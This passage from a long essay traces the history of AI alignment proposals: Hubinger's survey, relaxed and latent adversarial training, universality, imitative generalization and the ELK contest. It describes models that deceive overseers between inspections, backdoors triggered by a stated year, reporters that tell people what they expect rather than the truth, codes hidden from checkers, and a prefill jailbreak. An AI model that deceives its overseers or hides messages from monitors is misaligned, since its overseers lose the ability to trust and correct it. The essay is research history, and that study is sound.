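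The other two tests are about whether a safe method could compete with unsafe ones. A method meets the test of training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing its whole lead. For a team six months ahead of its rivals, a method that adds two months to training passes, but one that adds nine fails, however good the finished system is.

Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. In microscope AI, one of the proposals, people train a model to predict data and then study it to learn what it has discovered. This might be enough for a chief executive who makes a few important decisions. But it would be little use to a company that has to make thousands of small decisions and can't afford to pay a person to make each one, even if training were free.

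Hubinger included the two tests of competitiveness because doing nothing is also quite safe but doesn't help. Christiano had also cared about overhead, and his estimate of 20% was about training competitiveness. Hubinger says the distinction between the two kinds was new.

One reader doubted that training cost and performance needed to be separate criteria, arguing that if more training always improved a system, "too expensive to train" and "not good enough" would be the same complaint. Someone replied that most training setups eventually stop improving. In amplification, for example, a model that learns to imitate people consulting one another approaches HCH, and more training will not improve it much after that.

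### The list

| Proposal | What the model learns to do | Main safeguard for inner alignment | Uses amplification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Earn reward in an environment that favours honesty and cooperation | People inspect the trained model | No |
| 2. Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Imitate a person who can consult the model | Inspections at intervals during training | Yes |
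| 3. Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Imitate a person who can consult the model | Training penalises signs of danger | Yes |
| 4. Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Win the approval of a person who can consult the model | Training penalises signs of danger | Yes |
| 5. Microscope AI | Predict data, so that people can study what it learned | People check that the model only predicts | No |
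| 6. STEM AI | Solve problems in science, engineering and mathematics | People check that it thinks about nothing else | No |
| 7. Narrow reward modeling + transparency tools | Earn a reward learned from human feedback, in one domain | People inspect the model and the learned reward | No |
| 8. Recursive reward modeling + relaxed adversarial training | Earn a reward learned from a person who can consult the model | Training penalises signs of danger | Yes |
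| 9. Debate with transparency tools | Win debates against a copy of itself | The debaters inspect each other | No |
| 10. Amplification with an extra reinforcement learning objective + relaxed adversarial training | Imitate, and also help a person do well at a task | Training penalises signs of danger | Yes |
| 11. Amplification alongside reinforcement learning + relaxed adversarial training | Imitate, and also help a person predict a second model, which developers later discard | Training penalises signs of danger | Yes |

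Six of the 11 proposals build on amplification, Christiano's scheme. Five have "amplification" in their names, and Hubinger treats the sixth, recursive reward modeling, as another form of it.

Shah pointed out in his newsletter summary that seven of the 11 proposals have the same form. Each combines a recursive technique for outer alignment (amplification, recursive reward modeling or debate) with a technique for making the model robust. Two more add a robustness technique to a method that isn't recursive. Only microscope AI and STEM AI fit neither pattern.

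### Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with the help of a model, M. As in Cotra's loop, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, computing power and time, M would end up giving the same answers as the person it helps:

M = Amp(M)

The system that satisfies this equation is HCH, the endless tree of people consulting one another.

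A model could copy Amp(M) perfectly in training and still have aims of its own. In the second proposal, Amp(M) inspects M for deception or other dangers whenever developers update the model that the person consults. The third proposal makes the inspection part of training. Developers train M to reduce the sum of two quantities:

imitation error + estimated probability of catastrophe

The imitation error measures how far M's answers are from Amp(M)'s. The second quantity is Amp(M)'s estimate of how likely M is to do something catastrophic.

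Outer alignment depends on whether HCH is aligned. Hubinger is hopeful that it is, because HCH consists entirely of people, and developers can choose those people and tell them how to work. The people in HCH might still collectively follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. The penalty for catastrophe should not affect outer alignment if some model can both imitate HCH and convince the overseer that it is safe.

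The penalty matters for inner alignment because it applies throughout training, so it could steer the model away from deception before the model becomes deceptive. A model that is inspected only occasionally might become deceptive between inspections and then hide it. However, training with the penalty could instead produce a model that merely looks safe to the overseer.

A reader had raised this objection to Hubinger's earlier work on relaxed adversarial training. Hubinger replied that the overseer's test only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to fool the test. It could still happen to fit the test too closely, but he thought that problem was solvable.

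Hubinger hoped the overseer could test for something simpler than deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to deceive anyone for later gain. When a reader asked whether an algorithm could check for myopia or a person would have to judge it, Hubinger said nobody knew.

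Christiano's third condition was that the overseer be capable enough. For the version with occasional inspections, Hubinger wrote that the overseer is always at least as strong as the system that M was trained to imitate, but that M might become stronger than that system. When a reader asked, "so, do we have guarantees or not?", Hubinger answered that the overseer is guaranteed to match the imitated system but not M, which left Christiano's condition unproven.

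On training competitiveness, Hubinger thought imitation would probably work well for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Relaxed adversarial training may need much more of the overseer's attention than occasional inspections would. But the model learns to pass the check, so developers are less likely to end up with one that fails it.

Performance competitiveness depends on what HCH can do, and so on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones.

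### Training on approval instead

In approval-based amplification, M is trained to give answers that Amp(M) will rate highly, rather than to copy Amp(M)'s answers. One of Cotra's readers had complained that "IDA" covered both designs and asked for separate names. Hubinger names them separately, and his comparison supports the reader's view that the difference matters for safety.

The approval-based version leads to a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, which is generally not HCH. Showing that this tree is aligned requires understanding all those models as well as the people, and any of the models might learn to game the ratings. Hubinger therefore thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee outer alignment. Inner alignment could also be harder, since M has a direct incentive to fool its overseer, but training on approval might make M more helpful to the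 overseer.

The advantages are in competitiveness. People usually find it easier to judge a good answer than to produce one, so training on approval may be more efficient. M might also come up with ideas no person would have thought of, though some of them could be persuasive and wrong. Developers would notice the ones that failed quickly, but any that took years to fail would make the method look better than it was.

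Hubinger notes that one way to recover HCH is for the person to decide on an answer before seeing M's, then rate M's answer by how close it is to their own. This gives up the main advantage of approval, because M is no longer rewarded for giving a better answer than the person's.

Recursive reward modeling goes further in the same direction. M learns what people value from their feedback, then pursues it over many steps. One reader thought this would end up the same as imitation. Hubinger disagreed, because imitation copies both people's values and how they pursue them, while a model that maximises a learned reward might do things no person would.

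### A research programme in separate parts

The parts of Christiano's agenda depend on one another because each model helps oversee the next. In Hubinger's survey, amplification mainly addresses outer alignment, while another technique, such as relaxed adversarial training, addresses inner alignment.

Christiano asked whether amplification and distillation could preserve alignment round after round. The survey made its readers more likely to ask instead whether HCH was aligned and which add-on would handle inner alignment. Hubinger mostly considers where a perfect training process would end up, so he does not discuss Christiano's worry that small errors might grow from one round to the next.

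Shah questioned this definition of outer alignment. For almost any real-world objective, the best possible strategy may be to tamper with the scoring, but that is little evidence of what a trained model would do. Microscope AI probably fails Hubinger's own definition, although Hubinger thought it might be safe in practice. Shah was still glad the survey existed, because he knew of no other article that covered even one proposal in full.

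Readers began to think of the proposals as combinations of parts. One drew a diagram of the building blocks and found that amplification, relaxed adversarial training and transparency tools were the most widely used. Another graded all 11 proposals on two tests of his own, including whether he would trust the system in unfamiliar situations. He ranked narrow reward modeling above five of the six amplification proposals on trust, because he thought amplification was more trouble than it was worth. Someone who had read only Christiano's sequence would have found it harder to drop amplification and keep the rest.

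The parts of the proposals are less interchangeable than they look in the list. The overseer in the amplification proposals can ask the model to help check the model itself, while people using narrow reward modeling have to inspect the model without its help. Anyone who used relaxed adversarial training without amplification would have to find a capable overseer some other way.

Richard Ngo, who had contributed to Shah's newsletter, liked the survey but asked why Hubinger had chosen these 11 proposals, since he thought he could generate many more by recombining their parts. Ngo counted four recursive techniques (imitative amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate) and three robustness techniques. These make 12 simple pairs, of which the survey includes five. Hubinger had already told another reader that most of the proposals he left out were further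 combinations, such as recursive reward modeling with intermittent oversight, and that covering them separately would not add much. That reply did not explain why he chose these particular pairs.

Ngo suggested placing proposals along six dimensions instead:

- how much they depend on good human supervision
- how far they impose a fixed structure, such as a tree of subtasks
- how much AI systems compete with one another in training
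- how much they rely on language
- how much they rely on understanding the inside of a model
- how much they depend on the choice of training environment

Imitative amplification, for example, needs a lot of supervision because a person has to find a good action at every step, whereas with approval the person only has to recognise one. Ngo hoped the dimensions would help people invent new proposals, such as a version of STEM AI in which systems compete. Almost two years later, a reader was surprised that Ngo's post had only a few comments and that only one other post linked to it.

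Hubinger also recommended the survey to someone who was trying to sort alignment research into groups. The person had already reread it and found it unhelpful, because it explained how each proposal worked but not which ones belonged together. This is more a limitation than a mistake, since Hubinger had meant the survey as a comparison.

Other readers valued having everything in one place. The LessWrong moderator who added the survey to the site's curated posts said it had vastly improved their understanding of each proposal's strengths and weaknesses, though they found it dense. Another reader called it their favourite post and wanted a new edition every year. Hubinger liked the idea but did not want to keep a single list up to date. MIRI's *June 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the survey and its four tests. Hubinger also assessed imitative amplification, debate and microscope AI in a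 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*.

### From worst-case performance to latent adversarial training

Five of the 11 proposals use relaxed adversarial training, an idea that began with Christiano. In a February 2018 post that he later included in his sequence, he discussed how to ensure that a model never fails catastrophically, even in rare situations. One method is ordinary adversarial training, in which developers train the model on failures an adversary has found.

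The adversary may never find every failure. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would take 12 days to find and the 40th about 35,000 years, but the 40th could occur in the world at any time. He suggested making failures easier for the adversary to find.

Some inputs are impossible to produce in training. Christiano's example was a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factorised. The adversary can't supply the factors, but it can describe an input as containing them. Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it search for such descriptions, which he called pseudo-inputs, hence the name "relaxed adversarial training".

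Hubinger worked out the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), part of his research at OpenAI, where Christiano was his mentor. He first considered how far good behaviour in training can reassure anyone. Suppose a model behaves acceptably for n steps in training and people then use it for m steps under identical conditions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action is

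m / (m + n + 1)

After a million good steps, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps, but about 50% over the next million. A deceptive model would be worse, since it would look for signs that training was over. Hubinger suggested that it might wait for a particular date, such as 2030.

His penalty multiplies two estimates, both of which come from the amplified model:

P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably in that situation)

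If the factors of RSA-2048 have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.0009. The adversary looks for the description that maximizes this penalty. Christiano had wanted to restrict which descriptions the adversary could use. Hubinger's version depends less on such restrictions because it gives very unlikely situations little weight.

Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, tried the ordinary form of adversarial training first. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes how they trained a filter to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and built a tool to help people find examples that fooled it. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divided alignment into two problems, judging a system's actions and avoiding rare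 catastrophes. He said this division was "basically due to Paul Christiano" and referred to a blog post by Christiano.

Adam Jermyn proposed a more practical way to relax the adversary's task. In *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022), an adversary called the Surgeon changes the numbers inside the model while the model processes an ordinary input. The Surgeon doesn't need the factors of RSA-2048 if it can find the internal change they would cause. Developers then train the model to behave well despite the interference.

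Jermyn called this a form of relaxed adversarial training and thanked Hubinger for discussions. He warned that a Surgeon with too much freedom could make any model fail, and that the method would be too late if a model was already robustly deceptive. One reader doubted that finding the right internal change would be any easier than finding the right input.

The difference from ordinary adversarial training is small when written out. Let f be the first part of a network, which turns an input x into internal activations, and let g be the rest, which turns those into an output. The adversary chooses a change δ, within a size limit, to make the model's error as large as possible:

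- Ordinary adversarial training: g(f(x + δ))
- Latent adversarial training: g(f(x) + δ)

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues compared the two. They planted trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in models, then trained the models further without showing them the triggers. They also tested the models on kinds of attack not used in training.

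With image classifiers, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and robustness. The latent method improved this trade-off over ordinary adversarial training by 68% for new attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, but by only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features. In text classification on Redwood's dataset, the gains were about 1%. For a language model that generated text, the latent method removed trojans better with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, both methods made a trojan harder to remove.

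Casper and his colleagues credit the method to a 2018 paper on image recognition by Sankaranarayanan and others, who wanted to defend against conventional attacks. Their acknowledgements thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for "insightful posts on latent adversarial training". So researchers outside alignment had already developed the technique, but the posts probably helped suggest using it against unforeseen failures. Casper also joined the discussion under Jermyn's post, which makes a direct influence more likely. He and his colleagues cite Hubinger's 2019 post but not his survey.

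*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presented a more focused version four months later. Its adversary targets a specific harmful behaviour instead of any error. Casper helped supervise the work, and the paper describes it as closely related to his earlier study.

One test used an attack that writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. It succeeded 49% of the time against the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests reduced this to 14%, and adding both the new method and another form of adversarial training reduced it to 7%. The combination lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 64% to 61%. The researchers could still break through its defences by hand.

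Sheshadri and colleagues also removed hidden triggers without knowing what they were. They suggested that this solved the "sleeper agent" problem, which Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic had demonstrated earlier that year. Hubinger's team had trained a model to misbehave when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, much like his 2019 example, and found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen the behaviour. But the triggers that Sheshadri's team removed had been planted by researchers in fairly small models. The results don't show that the method would work on a model that had learned to deceive by itself, the case Jermyn had warned about.

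ARC, the organisation Christiano used to run, has approached rare failures differently. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be far too many inputs to search for the dangerous ones, and proposes estimating how likely a catastrophe is without finding an input that causes it. By August 2026, an ARC researcher was describing a plan to make such estimates from the structure a model acquires during training, and then to train the model to lower them. Hubinger's penalty also trains a model against an estimated probability of catastrophe, but an amplified model makes the estimate.

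## Three later ideas presented in three different ways

Most of the safeguards in Hubinger's survey depend on an overseer who can tell when a model has become dangerous. That is hard if the model has information the overseer lacks. Christiano published three ideas about this problem after his reading sequence began, and each reached readers in a different way. Adam Shimi, an outside reader, explained universality. Beth Barnes, a colleague, explained "learning the prior" under a new name. Christiano's organisation, ARC, presented eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in one long report and then offered prizes for solutions.

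### Universality and Shimi's explainer

Universality is roughly the requirement that an overseer knows everything that the system it supervises knows. Suppose a model recommends a bridge design and has worked out, without mentioning it, that the bridge will fail in high winds. An overseer that is universal for this model would also know about the flaw, so the model could not deceive it. The overseer could also use the model's knowledge, so a safe system might not have to be less capable than an unsafe one.

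The difficulty is defining what a model knows. Christiano's partial answer, which he called ascription universality, treats beliefs as numerical predictions and considers every reasonable way of attributing them to the model. The overseer can't be more accurate on every question, because the model will sometimes make a lucky guess. Christiano therefore asks which of the two a judge would trust. Say the overseer puts the chance of rain at 70% and the model puts it at 40%. The overseer passes if the judge would still rely on its forecasts after learning any finite set of facts about both sets of forecasts, including facts such as an unusually large gap between the two.

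Hardly anyone discussed universality in public. When Shimi looked in 2020, he found only one issue of Shah's newsletter and one reply by Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, although Shah and Hubinger both considered it among the most exciting ideas of recent years. Christiano's original post on Medium had no comments. One reader who commented on the forum's copy could not follow the opening definition, which compares a question-answering system A with a simpler computation C. The reader guessed that A was the whole team of people but did not know what C was.

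Shimi wrote "Universality Unwrapped" for people who lacked the time to work through Christiano's original post. He had read the post after hearing Shah praise the idea, and thought universality was a property that lets one system outperform others. He later decided that he had missed the point, and took Christiano to be mainly posing the open problem of what it means to understand a computation completely, with ascription universality as only a first attempt at an answer. Shimi therefore spent most of the explainer on intuitions and left the formal definition until near the end.

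Christiano, Hubinger and Shah all commented on Shimi's draft. Shimi had written that the overseer would need a different algorithm for each computation, but Christiano explained that only the resources it uses would change. Shimi also disliked relying on a judge, because the judge might be too stupid to see a risk. Hubinger reminded him that the overseer has to keep the judge's trust whatever the judge finds out about the two sets of beliefs, which is a much stronger condition. Shimi was still unsure it was strong enough.

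Shah thought the explainer was more accessible than Christiano's posts and more detailed than his own summary. Another reader objected to the word "universality" because the physicist David Deutsch had already used it in two books for a similar but different idea. At least one later post built on Christiano's version. Its author counted 60 uses of "belief" in Christiano's attempt at a definition, replaced that word, and proposed using universality to check the outputs of powerful AI systems for risks. But LessWrong's *Iterated amplification* index lists no post on universality, even though the idea is important to the scheme.

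Counting uses of the word "universality" probably underestimates how far the idea spread. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that Christiano had a simple description of the goal of an alignment technique, which was for people to know everything the model knows. That is very close to universality, but she did not use the term. She had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, so she did not need Shimi's explainer to learn the idea.

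### How learning the prior became imitative generalization

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) uses photographs of dogs to explain Christiano's next idea, a proposed remedy for a problem in training models to answer questions. Developers can train a model on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't check. But the model might learn to say what a person would say, even when it could give a more accurate answer.

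Suppose nobody can recognise a husky, but there is a set of labelled photos in which all the huskies are standing on snow. A second set has no labels, and some of its huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that a photo with many white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on the labelled photos but fails on the huskies on grass. People would find "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a much more sensible description of a husky.

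The scheme searches for a set of instructions, z, that people find plausible and that help them label the first set of photos correctly. It chooses the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the photos, and P(y | x, z) is how likely they think label y is for photo x if they follow the instructions. Barnes gives no figures, but suppose people find the wolf-like dog 1,000 times as plausible as the white pixels. Both rules fit the snowy photos equally well, so the sum is the same for both, and the wolf-like dog wins on the first term. Because people could not score every possible z themselves, models learn to predict their judgements.

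People then use the winning instructions to label some photos from the second set, and a model learns to imitate their labeling. Its training data includes huskies on grass, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from the snowy examples.

Barnes left out amplification to keep the explanation simple, although she thought people might need it, or debate, to use very long instructions. She also called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, mainly because nobody knew what form z should take. Written instructions can be too long and clumsy. A blind person using them to label dogs would have to calculate edges pixel by pixel. Barnes suggested a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, so that the person could read off whether it had found floppy ears or a fluffy coat. But the notes might be false. A network whose snow detector was labelled "husky" would do just as well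 on the snowy photos, so people would have to notice that neither ears nor fur affected the result.

One reader asked how this differed from training a system to predict the future and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that sound fishy. The answer was that such a system could give an explanation unrelated to its real reasoning. In Barnes's scheme, people must use z to make predictions, so a z that doesn't help them scores badly.

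Her post helped some people understand the idea. One reader, who had found Christiano's original hard to follow even after a few readings, wrote that they understood the scheme only after reading Barnes. Others still needed help, including a commenter whose summary had people using z to reason about the future during training. Someone had to correct it, because during training people can only be tested on the past.

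The new name spread quickly, but the old one remained in use. Barnes had introduced the new name with the words "What we're going to call" in a post based on work with Christiano, so he may have helped choose it. Shah's summary of her post still referred to "Learning the prior". By April, Filan was using "imitative generalization" to introduce his interview with Barnes, and Christiano used it himself that November. "Learning the smooth prior", a post published in April 2022, links to Barnes's explainer but echoes Christiano's original title.

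GreaterWrong lists more than 40 posts and comments that link to Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, some as recent as June 2026, though several are different copies of the same post. One link is in Hubinger's survey of 11 proposals, which came out more than seven months before Barnes's post, so he must have added it later. The links show that people kept sending readers to Barnes's retelling long after Christiano had moved on to harder cases, but they don't show which name people preferred.

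### Christiano's answer on whether amplification was current

Christiano used the new name when he replied to the newcomer who asked in 2021 whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. The newcomer had read one of Christiano's posts from March and thought Christiano had found problems with amplification and moved to "a different paradigm called Imitative Generalization".

He still found amplification plausible, but on 2 November he wrote that nobody had fully worked it out and that every specific version was unsatisfactory in some way. That was why he had described it as a research direction.

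He then gave two limits. The first was that amplification could not give a model some of the abilities that other training would. He referred the reader to his post "Inaccessible Information" for details. Barnes had given Filan a good example when discussing debate, which has the same weakness. A model may rely on a rule of thumb just because it worked on all the training data. To check the rule by splitting up the question, people would have to go through the data again. With a million training examples, each such question could need a million sub-questions.

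The other limit was on the size of the tree. Christiano still thought a tree could be arbitrarily large compared with what its overseer could do alone, but the models' ability now seemed to limit how large a usable tree could be. Barnes's work on debate had shown a problem with "obfuscated arguments", long arguments with a flaw that even the debaters can't find. Christiano had written about some of these difficulties before 2018, when it was unclear whether they would require a fundamental change or only small adjustments.

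His response, imitative generalization, goes through the data while searching for z, which people can then use to answer many questions. When a reader asked Barnes whether this made amplification safer or only more capable, she was reluctant to separate the two. Without z, people who wanted an answer that depended on a huge dataset could search the whole dataset each time, refuse to trust the model, or hope it was right. She counted the first two as losses of capability and the third as a safety problem.

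The new scheme relied on very similar assumptions to amplification, and the limits of HCH constrained both in basically the same way. Christiano saw his method of looking for any situation in which a strategy would fail as the paradigm behind both training strategies.

He contrasted this with recursive reward modeling, where people judge actions after seeing the consequences. The model can then use knowledge that people lack, as long as the results look good to them. But a group of weaker systems has to keep a stronger one in check, and failure could be catastrophic. In practice, he expected people to combine this method with judging plans in advance. The danger would then be a model that could overpower slightly weaker ones with a plan that didn't look dangerous beforehand. He thought this might happen only long after AI had changed the world. He was not comfortable relying on that delay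 in his own research, but he acknowledged that most people cared more about whether a method worked in practice.

Christiano said he and his colleagues were now focusing on the hardest cases for methods like imitative generalization and would write about them soon. Their report came out six weeks later.

### The ELK report

The Alignment Forum's topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* dates the forum's copy of the report to 14 December 2021. Christiano wrote the report with Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's 2018 summary had given IDA its name. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center called the report the clearest way to understand its work and invited questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused".

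The report begins with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates traps meant to stop thieves, and people watch the diamond on camera. One component of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor may know that the diamond is gone even though the video looks fine. ELK is the problem of training another component, the reporter, to tell people what the predictor knows.

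Two very different reporters would do equally well if trained the obvious way, on cases where people know whether the diamond is there. A direct translator gives the answer that matches the predictor's internal representation of what happened. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach by watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and in those cases people need the truth but can't supply the right answer for training.

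The Alignment Research Center uses this simple strategy to show how it does research. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would fail, and the builder tries again. To make the failures precise, the breaker often imagines that the predictor and the person each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network can be enormous and nothing like the person's, so direct translation may take far more computation than simulation. Readers can follow the moves one at a time and try to make the next one.

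### Paying people to understand it

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offered at least $5,000 for a strategy that survived all the counterexamples so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. An especially promising idea that ARC had not considered, or a reply that took a new idea to break, could win $50,000. Four people received a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made.

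The contest was also meant to teach. ARC said a major purpose was to support people while they learned enough to contribute, and included a section headed "Ask dumb questions!" Anyone could send a rough outline and hear whether it might qualify or had missed the point. Chi had learned what she had misunderstood only when Christiano read her guide, and the contest offered the same kind of correction to anyone who entered.

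According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won another $15,000 if he had not been on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the total awarded as $274,000, split between 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and the largest was $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000.

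Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, suggested a test based on continuity. Imagine that a thief hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, each time twice as fast as the last. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it move. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator would give nearly the same answers about both. A human simulator would report a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed.

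ARC awarded prizes for ideas like this even though it could still imagine how they would fail.

| Proposed way to favour honest reporters | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | The predictor may store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Reward answers that another AI finds useful | The reporter can hide a code in details that people are unable to check |
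| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter may read | Working out what a person will believe may take less information than finding out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's knowledge first | The best compression may itself work by simulating a person |

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The center said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This is some evidence that people who understand a problem find similar solutions without reading about them, though it is weaker than it looks because every entrant had the same report, list of counterexamples and advice on which directions seemed promising.

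Other explainers appeared during the contest and afterwards. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the EA Forum, introduced the vault in a few sentences and encouraged readers to enter the contest. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the problem to a general audience and called ELK "a technical report / contest / paradigm". The report was itself written as an introduction, but it was 50 pages long. In June 2022 someone who expected that length to put some people off published a summary of the report and the contest results that was less than a fifth as long.

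Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round of ARC's public contest for one proposal, and he and Holly Mandel won $5,000 for another. He later wrote an overview of ARC's research from inside the organisation. That fits the contest's aim of helping people understand ARC's methods, although it doesn't show how much he learned from entering.

Researchers kept working on the problem after the prizes ended. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, credits Christiano and ARC with identifying it, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes experiments on models trained to give wrong answers in certain situations. ARC turned to the theory behind heuristic explanations, and called one open problem in that theory, how to formalise the presumption of independence, central to its approach to ELK. The winning proposals seem to have mattered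 less. A LessWrong moderator who later recommended one of ARC's posts was not aware of any entry that people had found both new and incredibly promising.

### Differences besides presentation

Universality and imitative generalization are the fairest two to compare, because each had a careful explainer on the same forum, published within about a year of the other, and Christiano had helped with both. Of the two, only imitative generalization became a familiar term, so a careful explainer was not enough to make a term familiar.

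Barnes had an easier job than Shimi, because imitative generalization can be explained with a photo of a dog, while Shimi had to explain what it means for a computation to believe something. Barnes had also worked on the scheme herself, and Christiano went on using it, whereas Shimi was explaining a definition that its author had presented as provisional. Imitative generalization might still have spread further if the two had swapped subjects.

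ELK had advantages the other two ideas lacked, because ARC was hiring, answered questions and paid for good attempts. The 197 proposals don't show how many people would have tried the problem after reading the same report without a prize. EleutherAI's later work is better evidence of lasting interest because it came after the contest ended.

ELK also came last, and it addressed much of what the earlier ideas were about. Barnes had already warned that a model might give human-like answers when it knew better, which is what the human simulator does. Universality required an overseer that knows whatever the model knows, and a reliable reporter would do much to provide one. Anyone pursuing that goal in 2022 had little reason to return to the older definition, however well Shimi had explained it.

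## Papers, courses, later surveys and laboratory plans

Shimi, Barnes and the Alignment Research Center wrote mainly for people who already followed alignment research online. Other researchers were more likely to come across Christiano's ideas in technical papers, academic surveys and the safety plans of AI companies. Several of these texts cite a formal 2018 paper but use a name from Cotra's summary.

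### The 2018 amplification paper

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented iterated amplification as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor judge. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI trained to copy people's judgements would copy their mistakes, and finding out how well a real transit system works takes about ten years. In iterated amplification, a person asks copies of the AI about each design's costs, usefulness and risks, then decides how much each one matters. The AI learns from the combined answer.

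They wanted such a method because it could extend machine learning to new tasks and let developers rely less on crude stand-ins for what people want.

The paper's key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The margin can be small, since the model still has something to learn if ten copies together do 10% better than one. The paper does not set out Christiano's argument that each round must preserve alignment, so someone who read only the paper could easily take the scheme for a way to build more capable models.

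In the experiments, a model, X, learns to answer questions, starting from random answers. A person, H, splits a question into parts, X answers the parts, and H combines the answers. Asking a person to do this for every training question would be expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to predict what H would do. H′ and X then work together to produce the training examples for X.

The researchers tested this on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One task is like tracking a card through repeated shuffles. The same shuffle, σ, always rearranges 64 cards in the same way, and X has to say where card x ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program splits the question using two rules:

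- σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

For 13 shuffles, the program uses X to find where the card is after six, then where a card in that position would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. It can work out two or three shuffles without X. Once X has learned those, the program can use it to work out four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of 64 definitions.

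Christiano and his colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer to every training question. They wanted to show that a model could learn almost as quickly without seeing the correct answers to the full questions, and had not expected amplification to be faster. Amplification took modestly more training steps at worst, and about twice as much computation per question. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that splits questions, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

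The results also bear on Christiano's worry that errors might grow from round to round. An amplified answer is usually right only if several simpler answers are right. If X gets each of two sub-questions right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right about 98% of the time. X then learns to imitate the combined answers and does slightly worse. The researchers saw lower accuracy on questions that needed more levels of splitting, but training stayed stable and X learned the tasks. The errors were wrong answers to puzzles, so the experiments don't show whether a model's aims would drift.

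Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They also chose tasks with known answers so that they could check the results, but the scheme is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the answers.

The paper cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the work on expert iteration, but not Cotra's summary or Christiano's blog, where he explained why the scheme might be safe. It describes something close to HCH, an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person, but does not use the name.

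### DeepMind's reward modeling paper

A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification in which each new system learns from a model of people's ratings instead of by imitation.

Their main example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel to rate it would take a person far too long. The person could instead rate each novel with help from other AI systems that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these smaller jobs, so people can train the assistants by rating their work directly.

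The paper uses an analogy with logic, taken from earlier work on debate, to explain why this might reach harder tasks. A person who rates a system's proposal, x, is checking a claim of the form

∃x φ(x)

which means that some proposal is good. With an assistant, the claim becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

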